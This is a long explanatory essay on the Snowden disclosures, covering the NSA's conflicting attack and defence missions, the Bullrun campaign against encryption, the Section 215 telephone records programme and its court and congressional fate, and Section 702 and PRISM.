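# The Snowden disclosures and the loss of trust in intelligence agencies as guardians of cybersecurity

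## What Snowden revealed and why the NSA's double role mattered

Edward Snowden is an American computer specialist who in June 2013 gave journalists a large archive of secret documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), where he had worked as a contractor. The NSA is the part of the US Department of Defense that intercepts foreign communications, and it also helps protect American ones. The documents revealed that the agency collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk, without first selecting a suspect, and had secretly worked to weaken commercial encryption. The encryption story did the agency a different kind of harm, because engineers in many countries relied on standards that the NSA had helped write. The events of 2013 are still relevant because in 2026 the NSA took on a central and largely secret role in judging the risks of AI models.

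### Two missions in one agency

Greer (2010) observed that for most of its history the NSA worked in two separate arenas. Abroad, it practised signals intelligence, which is spying by intercepting communications and electronic signals. At home, it practised information assurance, which is protecting the government's own sensitive systems. Doing both caused little trouble as long as foreign targets and Americans used different equipment. Breaking a Soviet cipher machine, for example, did not expose American banks or hospitals, because they did not use those machines.

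The internet ended that separation. Clarke, Morell and colleagues (2013), a group of five whom President Obama had appointed to review the agency's work, explained the consequences to him in *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*. Soldiers, terrorists and ordinary citizens now use the same phones, routers and operating systems, so a flaw that the NSA can exploit on a battlefield also leaves civilians vulnerable. Suppose an analyst finds a flaw in a router that a foreign ministry and an Ohio hospital both use. The armed forces could once order their own technicians to repair their machines in secret, but nobody can give the hospital such an order. The repair has to go out to many private owners, and the foreign ministry can install it too. The agency can therefore protect the hospital only by telling the manufacturer about the flaw and losing its own access to the ministry.

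An agency responsible for both attack and defence can favour attack without acting in bad faith. Clarke and four colleagues noted that people who have found a way into a system may be reluctant to see a patch that shuts them out. Senior managers also see the intelligence that a successful intrusion brings in, while steady defensive work produces few dramatic successes to show them. The argument for keeping the two roles together is that experts get better at each by practising the other. The reviewers accepted this, but thought the two groups could share what they knew under separate directors.

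Because of the NSA's double role, outsiders cannot tell whether a change it recommends to a cipher closes a hole that only its own mathematicians have found or opens a new one. The agency's advice is therefore useful only to the extent that people trust its motives, and the experts whom Clarke and colleagues consulted reported a lack of trust that the NSA was committed to defence at all.

### June to December 2013

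Snowden left for Hong Kong on 20 May 2013 with four laptops, according to *Cyber-Securitization in Light of the Snowden Revelations* (Moghior, 2025). The first story, published in the *Guardian* on 5 June, revealed a secret court order that required the telephone company Verizon to hand over information on all calls in its systems on an "ongoing, daily basis", according to the extract in NFOIC's *NSA collects phone records, user data of millions of civilians* (2013). A story about PRISM, a program under which the NSA obtained foreigners' communications from American internet companies, followed a day later.

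On 21 June the *Guardian* revealed that since 2011 GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had been intercepting the fibre-optic cables that carry internet traffic in and out of the country, in an operation called Tempora. In Human Rights Watch's *UK* (2013), the group's Benjamin Ward asked the government for clear answers about the operation's scale. The Express Tribune's *Secret access* (2013) reported that by then the United States had filed espionage charges against Snowden and asked Hong Kong to detain him. He flew to Moscow on 23 June. Obama announced his review group on 27 August.

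The *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and ProPublica jointly published the encryption story on 5 September. In October, the news that the NSA had tapped Chancellor Angela Merkel's telephone caused genuine anger in Germany. Dover (2014) pointed out in *The World's Second Oldest Profession*, however, that several of the European governments that complained ran similar operations themselves. Clarke and colleagues delivered their report, with 46 recommendations, on 12 December, and the White House published it six days later.

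### Bullrun

The NSA kept its successes against encryption secret under the code name Bullrun. *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption* (Ball, Borger and colleagues) described a campaign that began in 2000 and cost billions of dollars. Some of it was ordinary code-breaking with very fast computers, but much of it bypassed the mathematics of encryption. The agency broke into computers to read messages before they were encrypted, kept an internal database of keys for particular commercial products, and obtained help from companies by agreement or court order. It also used its standing as the world's most experienced maker of codes to introduce weaknesses into published standards. Suspicion immediately fell on Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the civilian standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had approved in 2006.

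The best evidence for the deliberate weakening is the agency's own budget request. In *SIGINT Enabling* (2013), the NSA asked for 141 civilian posts and $254.9 million for the coming year, after $275.4 million in 2012 and $298.6 million in 2011. It planned to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems", influence standards for public-key technology, and make the world market in cryptography easier for its code-breakers to deal with. Those who knew of the changes would be able to exploit the products, but to "the consumer and other adversaries" the systems' security would remain "intact". That phrase counts buyers of encryption products as adversaries, though the wording may simply be careless.

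The NSA invited makers of encryption products to its Commercial Solutions Center so that it could help improve American security. Ball and colleagues reported that a top-secret document suggests the agency's hacking division used the same programme to build relationships with firms and insert vulnerabilities into their products. The evidence is a single document, and the reporters were careful to say only that it "suggests" this. Still, companies that had come for defensive advice could no longer be sure whether they had been dealing with the agency's defensive side or its hacking division.

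The files showed that the NSA still could not break some encryption, and Snowden himself said that strong systems could be relied on if properly implemented. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence defended the agency, saying that deciphering coded communications had always been its stated task and that intelligence agencies would not be doing their job if they left terrorists' codes alone. That is a fair defence of code-breaking, but it does not answer the objection the cryptographer Matthew Green put to the reporters, that whoever builds a back door cannot expect to be the only one to use it.

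### Clipper and AES

The NSA had pushed for a weaker encryption standard before. In the 1970s, when NIST (then the National Bureau of Standards) wanted a cipher for government data, it had no cryptographer on its staff and asked the NSA to evaluate the proposals. IBM, whose design won, wanted a 64-bit key, but the NSA successfully pressed for 56 bits, which left an attacker 1/256 as many keys to try. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) report in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* that an internal NSA history confirmed the pressure decades later. In 1998, a machine that cost $250,000 found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

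The quarrel became public in April 1993, when people learned of the Clipper chip, which would encrypt communications with a classified algorithm designed by the NSA. The government would split each chip's key among federal agencies, which could recombine the parts when officials wanted to listen. NIST asked for comments on making the scheme a federal standard. Only 2 of the 320 it received were in favour, but it approved the standard in February 1994. Later that year the researcher Matt Blaze showed how a user could have the encryption while denying the government the key. Opponents ranged from the American Civil Liberties Union to the televangelist Pat Robertson, and by 1996 the White House had backed down.

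Kostyuk and Landau report that a joint working group, with three members each from the NSA and NIST, settled such questions, and that on Clipper the NSA's members overrode objections from NIST's. The agreement between the agencies gave the NSA's lead role to its deputy director for information security, but the NSA had filled the position with someone from signals intelligence. The side of the agency that read other people's messages therefore represented it on how Americans should protect theirs. Almost nobody outside knew this until much later, so NIST appeared to have ignored everyone and took the blame.

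NIST repaired its reputation with its next cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). In 1997 it published draft criteria, took comments on them, and settled them only after a public workshop. Cryptographers around the world then submitted fifteen complete designs, only one of which had purely American authors, and spent the following years attacking one another's work in print and at conferences. The worry was that the NSA would enter a design of its own, which people might not trust if it won, or would tell NIST in confidence of a flaw in someone else's, which NIST would then have to reject without saying why. The NSA did neither. Rijndael, designed by two Belgians, won and became the standard in 2001. The bodies that set standards for Wi-Fi and secure web traffic soon adopted it, and the NSA later approved it for classified data.

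The cryptographers were won over because they did not have to take anyone's word. The people best able to find a weakness had every incentive to look for one and publish it, so the NSA's intentions hardly mattered. The goodwill that NIST earned this way extended to its other standards, including some that had not received such thorough scrutiny.

### Consent to a secret measure

In international relations, securitization is a theory of how governments obtain consent for exceptional powers. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). According to *Contesting the State Securitization of Cyberspace* (Georgieva, 2015), an actor securitizes an issue by presenting it as a threat to the existence of something worth protecting, and so as grounds for emergency measures. The theory requires an actor, a threat, an exceptional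 measure, and an audience that accepts or refuses. American surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 seems to fit easily. The president and senior officials were the actors, terrorism was the threat, surveillance on a new scale was the measure, and Congress and the public were the audience.

The audience had accepted that terrorism was a grave danger and, in a general way, that the government should do more about it. But it had not accepted the daily collection of everyone's call records, because nobody had told it about the measure or asked for its approval. This raises the question of whether an audience can accept a measure it has never been told about.

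One solution, which Moghior credits to the journalist Glenn Greenwald, is that once people have accepted the threat, officials can secretly add further measures as part of a package without new approval. This is probably what happened, but as an account of consent it is too broad, because it treats the public as having agreed to whatever officials later add, with no chance to refuse. One might instead define the audience as only the people who did know, namely the judges of the secret surveillance court and some members of Congress. The theory then works again, but it explains only the consent of a few dozen people with security clearances.

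Bullrun is even harder for securitization theory to explain. Its campaign began in 2000, before the attacks that supposedly prompted the package of exceptional measures. The public had also debated a very similar measure, Clipper, for three years and rejected it. "And they went and did it anyway, without telling anyone," the cryptographer Paul Kocher told Ball and colleagues. Clipper and Bullrun were different schemes, and one can reject government-held keys without having a view on secret flaws in standards, but both were meant to guarantee access to encrypted messages. In the language of securitization, the move failed and the exceptional measure followed anyway, contrary to the theory. Georgieva treats Snowden as a rival securitizing actor, who named surveillance itself as the danger and took that claim to the audience that officials had left out.

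It helps to separate three questions that the public debate tended to run together: whether a programme is legal, whether it is effective, and whether it is legitimate. Judges decide legality by comparing the programme with statutes and the constitution, but they can do so only if somebody brings them a case, and before 2013 the surveillance court normally heard from the government alone. Judging effectiveness means examining actual investigations and asking what would have turned out differently without the programme. The review group did this for the telephone records and found no case in which they had been crucial. The ACLU's *The Nine Things You Should Know About the NSA Recommendations* (2013) listed this finding first.

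Legitimacy is the acceptance, by those affected, that a body has the right to exercise its power. Surveys measure it roughly. Formal consultations do too, and 2 comments in favour out of 320 is a clear result. Perhaps the best test is what people do when they are free to go elsewhere, as the engineers who chose AES were. A programme can pass one of these tests and fail another. Dover noted that Europeans were shocked to find their oversight bodies working properly, under their existing rules, alongside dragnet surveillance. Clarke and colleagues similarly told the president that collection is not good policy just because it is legal. Judges and auditors with clearances can examine legality and effectiveness behind closed doors, but they cannot examine legitimacy there because the people whose acceptance is in question are excluded.

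### Whistleblower or traitor

People still dispute whether Snowden was right to leak the documents. He said his "sole motive" was to inform the public of what the government did in its name and against it. His lawyer, Ben Wizner, argued in IBTimes UK's *Congressional report finds Edward Snowden did 'tremendous damage' to US* that Snowden and the journalists had brought the oversight that Congress was supposed to provide, and that historic reforms followed. The case for the leaks is strongest for the documents on telephone records and encryption, because people outside a small group with security clearances did not know about these activities and so could not object to them.

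But officials condemned the disclosures from the start. John Boehner, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, called Snowden a traitor, and a Justice Department spokesman spoke of "serious harms" to national security, according to Fox News' *Congressional report slams NSA leaker Edward Snowden*. The House Intelligence Committee's *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) sets out the main points of the official case. After a two-year review, the committee concluded that Snowden had done "tremendous damage". It said he had removed 1.5 million documents, most of them about military and intelligence programmes that had no bearing on anyone's privacy, and that because of some of the disclosures the agencies had lost sources of intelligence that had saved American lives. The committee also denied that he was a whistleblower. The law protects people who take evidence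 of wrongdoing to the proper officials or to Congress, and the committee found no sign that he had tried to do so. It added that his mass downloads began eight months before the misleading testimony to Congress that he later described as his breaking point. All the committee's members, from both parties, signed a letter urging Obama not to pardon him, according to WGBH's *House Intel Panel* (2016).

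Barton Gellman, one of the four journalists who had received the archives, responded within days in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. The committee had written that Snowden never obtained a high-school equivalency diploma, but Gellman had seen the state's record of the test, which Snowden passed with 3550 points when he needed 2250. The figure of 1.5 million was a guess, since the NSA's director had said the agency could count only what Snowden had touched or might have downloaded. Gellman acknowledged that he was not neutral, but his corrections are specific and undermine the committee's portrayal of Snowden as a habitual liar.

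They do much less to weaken the claim that the leaks caused damage, and Gellman thought the leaks had done some harm, though much less harm than good. Dover was unpersuaded by official claims that they had given comfort to the enemy, because serious jihadists had long since stopped trusting their telephones. That is a reasonable point about jihadists, but Russia and China could learn from documents on military programmes however careful they already were with their own communications. The House Intelligence Committee at first published only a three-page summary of its review, and later released the full text with passages blacked out. It conceded that the full extent of the damage was unknown and that the intelligence agencies had assessed only a small part of what Snowden took. To judge the harm, the public therefore has to rely largely on the word of the institutions whose trustworthiness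 the leaks had called into question.

Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and other companies encrypted the private links between their data centres after Gellman and a colleague reported that the NSA was tapping such links at large internet companies. The NSA lost a source, and the companies' customers, many of them American, became harder for anyone to spy on. The encryption therefore counts as damage to the NSA's signals intelligence mission but as an improvement for its other mission, information assurance.

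## The telephone records programme

The Verizon order that the *Guardian* published on 5 June 2013 was one of a series. Since May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA Court), which authorizes foreign-intelligence surveillance and mostly works in secret, had ordered telephone companies to hand over their call records, renewing the orders about every ninety days. The court relied on Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress had passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The fullest public account is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent US body that reviews counterterrorism programmes. The board's five members read classified files and had the NSA demonstrate the system.

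### From one number to a million

Each order obliged a company to send the NSA its new call records every day. A record showed the two telephone numbers and the date, time and length of the call. This is metadata, meaning data about a communication but not its content. The records contained no names, though officials could easily find those elsewhere. The companies also removed the data showing which mast a mobile phone had used. Most of the calls were between people inside the United States. The NSA kept the records for five years.

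Analysts could search the records only by starting from a "seed", usually a telephone number. One of 22 designated officials first had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the seed was connected with a terrorist group named in the court's order. The software then found every number that had been in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second hop), and every number in contact with those (the third). The NSA called this contact chaining. If a suspect often called a number unknown to the agency, and the owner of that number often called a second suspect, the first hop alone would give analysts no reason to look further, but the second would connect the two suspects.

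If every telephone has 100 contacts and no two telephones share any, the first hop reaches 100 numbers, the second 10,000 and the third 1,000,000. Stopping after two hops would yield 10,100 numbers instead of 1,010,100, so the third hop supplies 99 per cent of the total. PCLOB assumed 75 contacts in its example and reached more than 420,000 numbers from one seed. For the roughly 300 seeds that the NSA used in 2012, PCLOB calculated a total of over 120 million. These figures are upper limits, because friends and relatives call one another and so appear in the same chains more than once. Even a tenth of the 120 million would be 12 million numbers, nearly all belonging to people whom nobody suspected of anything.

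In late 2012 the FISA Court allowed the NSA to run these searches automatically and to keep the results in a separate database, the "corporate store". Once a number came within three hops of a seed number, analysts could search its records in the store for any valid foreign-intelligence purpose, without showing suspicion. The court's orders did not require the NSA to log what analysts did in the store.

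### How every call became "relevant"

President George W. Bush ordered the collection in October 2001 on his own authority. After the *New York Times* revealed another part of the same secret programme in December 2005, the telephone companies grew nervous about supplying records without a court order. Government lawyers then turned to Section 215 as a legal basis, since it allowed the FBI to ask the FISA Court for business records. From March 2006 the FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation".

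The government acknowledged that almost none of the nation's calls had anything to do with terrorism, but argued that the records were all relevant. It reasoned that terrorists' calls were somewhere among the billions that Americans make, and that contact chaining could find them only if the NSA already held all the records. It concluded that every record was necessary to the search and therefore relevant to the investigation.

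The lawyers took this reasoning from a 2004 FISA Court decision that had allowed the NSA to collect internet metadata in bulk. However, that decision covered only channels relatively likely to carry terrorists' messages, and the government's memorandum did not discuss the difference. It also did not discuss the wording of Section 215, under which the FBI, not the NSA, receives the records. Judge Malcolm Howard approved the application in May 2006 in a ten-page order that gave no legal reasoning. No FISA Court judge wrote an opinion explaining the programme until August 2013, after the leak.

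A majority of PCLOB's members thought the argument circular. If records become relevant because the government has a tool that works by searching all of them, the word "relevant" limits nothing, and better tools make more records relevant. The same argument could justify collecting everyone's bank, hotel and library records, since terrorists use those services too. The government cited cases in which courts had let litigants obtain very large sets of documents to find a few useful ones. The board replied that the facts of each case had limited those requests. For example, investigators who suspect a doctor of fraud may demand all of that doctor's records, but not the records of every doctor in the country.

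Two members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed. Both thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable, and Cook counted at least fifteen federal judges who had authorized the programme. Nearly all of them sat on the FISA Court and had heard only from the government, which makes the number less impressive. But one, Judge William Pauley in New York, heard both sides in open court and found the programme lawful in December 2013.

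The dissenters also disagreed with the majority about secrecy. In early 2006 Congress was publicly debating how far to limit Section 215, while government lawyers were secretly preparing to base the programme on it. Congress later extended the provision twice without changing it, and the government cited those extensions as approval. The majority held that the government should not base a lasting programme that affects Americans' rights on a reading of a law that nobody could guess from its text. Cook replied that officials had briefed the proper committees, and Brand did not accept that a programme is legitimate only if its legal justification is public. Brand's position is easy to defend for operational details, such as which numbers served as seeds, but much harder to defend for the meaning of a statute, because voters who do not know what a law permits cannot ask their representatives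 to change it.

### What officials told the court and the Senate

In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers learned that the NSA had been breaking the court's rules every day. The agency automatically compared incoming call records with an "alert list" of nearly 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had passed the suspicion test. Officials had sworn to the court that the system worked differently. The NSA said it had thought the rules covered only "archived" data. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity". General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told the court that no single person had fully understood how the system worked technically.

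Walton wrote that he no longer had confidence that the government was doing its utmost to comply. But he let the collection continue, because the government had repeatedly told him it was vital to national security. For six months the NSA had to ask the court's permission for each number it wanted to search. It then regained its old powers under more detailed rules. PCLOB saw no evidence of bad faith. Brand pointed out that the government had reported the violations itself and corrected them under the court's supervision, years before the leak. This is good evidence that secret oversight can catch breaches of its own rules. It was much less able to test the claim that the programme was vital, because Walton had to rely on what the government told him.

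Congress received less accurate information in public. On 12 March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans". "No, sir," Clapper answered, then, "Not wittingly." Wyden sat on the Intelligence Committee and knew the answer was false, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining why. His office had sent Clapper the question a day earlier, and afterwards gave him a chance to correct his answer, which he did not take. Snowden later called this testimony his breaking point.

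After the leak, Clapper first said he had replied in the "least untruthful manner" he could. Later that month he wrote to the committee that his answer had been "clearly erroneous" and that he had not been thinking of Section 215. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that he knew the true answer and the second implies that it did not occur to him. Saying yes would have exposed a classified programme, but he could have offered to answer in a closed session, as officials often do.

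### From 54 plots to one case

When the programme became public, officials defended it by citing its results. Alexander told Congress in June 2013 that the NSA's surveillance had helped prevent more than fifty terrorist events, and the figure of 54 soon circulated as a count of disrupted plots. But the list covered both Section 215 and Section 702, a separate provision for targeting foreigners abroad. At a Senate hearing in October, under questioning by Patrick Leahy, Alexander agreed that not all 54 were plots and that only 13 had any connection with the United States. PCLOB found that only 12 of the 54 involved the telephone records.

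Obama's review group had already found no case in which the records were crucial, and PCLOB examined their value in more detail. For each of the 12 cases its members asked what the records had contributed, and whether investigators could have learned the same thing by asking companies for a particular suspect's records. They sorted the contributions into seven types, and a case could count under more than one:

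| What the records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
| Helped to rank leads quickly in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Arguably identified an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Directly helped to discover a plot | 0 |
| Directly helped to disrupt a plot | 0 |

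The case officials mentioned most often was Najibullah Zazi's 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway. The NSA had intercepted emails in which an unknown person in the United States asked an al-Qaeda courier how to mix explosives. The FBI identified Zazi with a national security letter, a demand for records that needs no judge's approval, and followed him from Colorado to New York, where he realized he was under surveillance and gave up. The bulk telephone records produced one concrete result, a previously unknown number for Adis Medunjanin, an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

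The records may have identified a new suspect in only one case, that of Basaaly Moalin, a Somali immigrant in San Diego. In 2007 the NSA noticed an indirect link between his number and one in Somalia that it associated with the terrorist group al-Shabaab. It told the FBI, which had investigated Moalin some years earlier and closed the case for lack of information. In 2013 a jury convicted him and three other men of sending money to al-Shabaab. The sum was $10,900, according to Justia's *United States v. Moalin* (2020), and prosecutors did not charge them with planning an attack. PCLOB thought that the FBI might well have found Moalin without the tip, because his number had already come up in other investigations. The NSA had also started from one known Somali number, so it may not have needed everybody's records to trace the connection, though ordinary methods might have taken longer.

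### The programme as insurance

Defenders replied that counting disrupted plots was the wrong test of the programme. Officials compared it to a burglar alarm or fire insurance, which is worth having even if there has never been a burglary or a fire. Brand argued that its main benefit was immediate access to the data in a crisis, and that its full usefulness might not be apparent until the next large plot. Cook saw value in ruling out American connections, because investigators could then concentrate on more dangerous people.

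The best example the programme's defenders gave was the attacks of 11 September 2001, which happened before it began. In early 2000 Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the hijackers, telephoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA listened to the calls but did not know where he was calling from. Michael Morell, a former member of Obama's review group, wrote in December 2013 that the programme would probably have prevented the attacks had it existed. PCLOB's majority answered that the CIA already knew that Mihdhar had a US visa and had failed to tell the FBI. The NSA also had the safe house's number, so it could have asked American companies which of their customers had called it.

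The argument for keeping the programme as insurance is partly right. Major attacks are rare, and seven years without a decisive success do not prove that the programme would never have one. But if it is judged only by what it might do one day, no result could count against it, so it has to be compared with the alternatives. Bulk collection was meant to offer faster searches, older records and longer chains of contacts than requests about individual suspects. The board looked for a case in which any of these advantages had produced a result that investigators could not have obtained otherwise, and found none. The programme had also given no warning of the subway plot or of the attempted bombings of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 and of Times Square in 2010, which were the kind of attack it was meant to insure against.

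### The end of bulk collection

PCLOB voted three to two in January 2014 to recommend that the government end the programme. All five members agreed that, in the meantime, the government should drop the third hop and keep the records for a shorter time. That month, Obama limited searches to two hops and required that the FISA Court approve seeds in advance, except in emergencies.

On 7 May 2015 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 had never authorized the programme. Steptoe's *Second Circuit Declares NSA's Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful* quotes the judges' objection that the government was calling records relevant because they might prove useful "at some unknown time in the future". The ACLU, which brought the case, highlighted the judges' warning that the same logic would allow the government to store metadata from everyone's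 financial and medical records. Justia's *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015) records that the judges did not decide whether the programme was constitutional and did not order the NSA to stop.

Congress had little time to respond because Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June. Members were already arguing over whether to renew it unchanged, restrict it or let it lapse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection*. On 2 June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection under Section 215. The companies would keep the records and, if the FISA Court agreed that there was reasonable suspicion about a particular number, send the NSA those within two hops of it. The act also provided for independent lawyers to argue before the FISA Court when a case raised a new question of law, a reform close to one that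 all five members of PCLOB had supported. The old programme ended that November.

The new programme soon ran into trouble. In 2018 the NSA discovered that companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. It could not reliably separate these from the rest, so it began deleting everything it had collected under the act since 2015. Greg Nojeim, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told FCW, a government technology magazine, that one bad record in the first hop can bring in a huge number in the second. If a company wrongly lists a number as a suspect's contact, the NSA also receives the records of everyone that number's owner has called. Even under the new programme, the agency obtained more than 434 million records in 2018, some of them duplicates, by targeting only 11 people.

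The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019, and PCLOB reported on it in February 2020. Two of the board's members, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, noted that it had cost more than $100 million over three years. It had produced 15 intelligence reports, at nearly $7 million each, and only two contained information the FBI did not already have. One led the FBI to vet a person and take no further action, and the other led to a foreign-intelligence investigation (Setzer, 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*). According to PCLOB's report, two other members, Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze, attributed the low yield partly to changes in technology since the first programme began. A tool that maps telephone calls finds less when people communicate through messaging apps.

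The Trump administration nevertheless asked Congress to make the authority permanent. Congress had already extended it from December 2019 to 15 March 2020, but could not agree on a further renewal, and it lapsed. Herchenroeder (2020), in *PCLOB Declines to Release Report on Surveillance-Related Order*, reported the view of Richard Burr, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, that the president could still use the same surveillance powers without Congress under Executive Order 12333, which governs much American intelligence work. PCLOB had written a detailed report on the order, but intelligence officials directed the board not to release it.

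In September 2020 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on Moalin's appeal. It held that the old programme had broken the law because the government collected the records without first showing that they were relevant to a particular investigation. EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief in the case, announced in *Appeals Court* (2020) that the court had found the programme "likely unconstitutional". Its headline is a little stronger than the ruling, which discussed the constitutional problem at length without deciding it. The judges read the classified file and upheld all four convictions because they concluded that the call records had not tainted the evidence at trial. Lawfare's *NSA Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful, Appeals Court Rules* reported that they also found officials' public statements about the programme's role in the case "inconsistent"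 with that file, which meant that the programme's one arguable success was smaller than officials had told the public.

### Exposure, courts, Congress or poor results

The courts contributed least on their own. The FISA Court found serious violations in 2009 but let the collection continue. The Second Circuit ruled against the programme only after two years of public controversy and did not order the collection to stop. The Ninth Circuit ruled nearly five years after the programme had ended. But the Second Circuit's judgment, in May 2015, made it much harder for Congress to renew Section 215 in the same words and claim that it covered bulk collection.

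Congress wrote the ban when an expiry date in the original law forced it to vote. Earlier expiry dates had also forced votes, but each time Congress had extended Section 215 without any public discussion of the telephone records. By 2015 the public knew about them. The leak also made the lawsuits possible. The ACLU, a Verizon customer, could use the leaked order to show that the NSA was collecting its records, and Moalin learned of the programme's part in his case only when an FBI official described it to Congress after the leak.

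The telephone programme produced almost no useful results in seven years, yet officials kept telling the FISA Court that it was vital. Exposure probably mattered most in ending it, because people who did not depend on the programme could then examine the results. Poor results can also end a secret programme without a leak. In 2011 the NSA stopped the bulk collection of internet metadata that the court had approved in 2004, after concluding that its value was limited.

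Congress had openly debated the replacement programme, which PCLOB said rested "unambiguously" on a statute. The NSA shut it down a year before the authority lapsed because it was expensive, error-prone and rarely useful, not because of a leak or court ruling.

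## PRISM and Section 702 before Congress and the European courts

The second surveillance programme that Snowden exposed in June 2013 outlived the first, which collected call records. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the NSA collects the contents of foreigners' emails, calls and messages, and American companies have to help it. This material has been far more useful than the call records, and Congress renewed the law in 2018 and 2024. The law lapsed in June 2026, but the collection continues. Americans object that the government searches the material for their messages without a warrant. Foreigners, who are the programme's targets and cannot vote for Congress, took their objections to the European courts.

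### Choosing the targets

Section 702 and the telephone programme both grew out of a secret order of October 2001, part of which allowed the NSA to intercept certain international communications without a warrant. After the *New York Times* revealed this part, the government brought the interception under the FISA Court, where a judge soon required the court itself to find probable cause for each foreign number and address. Officials complained that this slowed them down. Congress passed a temporary law in August 2007 and Section 702 in July 2008, after substantial debate. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) stressed that anyone could read the outline of the programme in the statute, which was not true of the telephone programme.

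For an ordinary surveillance order, the government must persuade the FISA Court that a particular person is probably a foreign power or its agent and uses the telephone or account to be monitored. Preparing an application can take weeks. Under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence instead send certifications to the court once a year. These name the kinds of intelligence the government wants, such as information on international terrorism, and set out rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' messages and searching the results. The judges approve the rules or demand changes, but NSA analysts choose the targets, and only other officials in the executive branch review their choices.

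The NSA may target any foreigner it reasonably believes to be abroad and likely to communicate intelligence of a certified kind. HPSCI Minority's *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026), which the Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee issued in support of renewal, lists "spies, terrorists, weapons proliferators, cartel leaders, and hackers" as targets. As PCLOB pointed out, the law also lets the NSA target someone who has done nothing wrong but knows something about a suspected terrorist.

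The government estimated that it had 89,138 targets in 2013. By 2025 the number had risen to 349,823, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an overview by the anoni.net community. If every target needed an ordinary court order, the FISA Court would have to approve about 960 a day.

### PRISM and the reports of "direct access"

PCLOB explained PRISM with an invented foreigner, John Target, who the NSA believes is discussing terrorism through an American email company. The NSA selects his email address, and the FBI sends it to the company on the NSA's behalf. The company must then hand over every message to or from that address until the government withdraws the request. The NSA receives all of these messages, and the CIA and FBI may receive copies. The NSA can select only a specific address or number, so it cannot ask a company for all messages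 that contain the word "bomb" or mention a particular name.

The first newspaper stories were much more alarming. On 6 June 2013 the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA had direct access to the servers of nine companies, including Google, Facebook and Apple. Their basis was an NSA slide that referred to "collection directly from the servers". The companies denied it, and PCLOB's account supports their denial. If the NSA had direct access, only its own rules would keep an analyst out of anybody's account. Under PRISM, the company knows which accounts the government has asked for and can challenge the government's orders in the FISA Court.

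The companies' denials were true of PRISM, but the NSA also tapped the private links between their data centres, without their knowledge and outside Section 702. Readers who had concluded in June that the NSA could get the companies' data without asking were therefore partly right, although PRISM did not work that way.

### Upstream collection from the cables

In 2011 PRISM supplied 91 per cent of the internet communications that the NSA obtained under Section 702. The rest came from "upstream" collection, in which the companies that run the internet's main cables and switches help the NSA pick messages out of passing traffic. Filters are meant to discard messages between two people in the United States. The equipment then screens what remains and keeps anything that contains a selected address. In 2011 it was keeping about 26.5 million internet transactions a year.

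Until 2017 upstream collection also captured emails that were neither to nor from a target but mentioned a target's address in the body. The NSA could also acquire a bundle of messages because one of them contained a selected address. The filters meant to exclude domestic messages sometimes failed, for example when a message between two Americans passed through a foreign server. The FISA Court estimated in 2011 that the NSA might be collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year.

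The court learned of the scale only because the government wrote in May 2011, a month after applying for its yearly approval, that upstream collection was broader than it had told the judges. Judge John Bates asked for a statistical sample, held a hearing and ruled in October that some of the NSA's rules for handling the messages violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. He told the government to fix the rules or stop upstream collection. The NSA fixed them and later deleted what it had collected earlier. In April 2017, after admitting further violations, it stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target.

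Bates was much firmer than Walton had been with the telephone programme in 2009. He could be, because his order required changes to the rules but did not affect PRISM, the larger source.

PCLOB concluded that Section 702 is not bulk collection, because an analyst has to choose each target. That is right about what the NSA keeps, but upstream equipment has to examine the messages of a great many non-targets to find the few it keeps. The distinction will do little to reassure people who object to a machine scanning their email.

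### What the programme achieved

PCLOB's five members, who had split three to two over the telephone records, agreed in 2014 that Section 702 was valuable. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism drew on information collected under it. The board counted about thirty cases in which Section 702 had provided the first sign of an unknown plot or terrorist, but none in which the telephone records had directly helped to discover a plot. Emails intercepted under Section 702 exposed Najibullah Zazi's subway plot. Section 702 was fairly clearly more useful because it let the NSA read what selected people wrote rather than look for patterns in everybody's calls.

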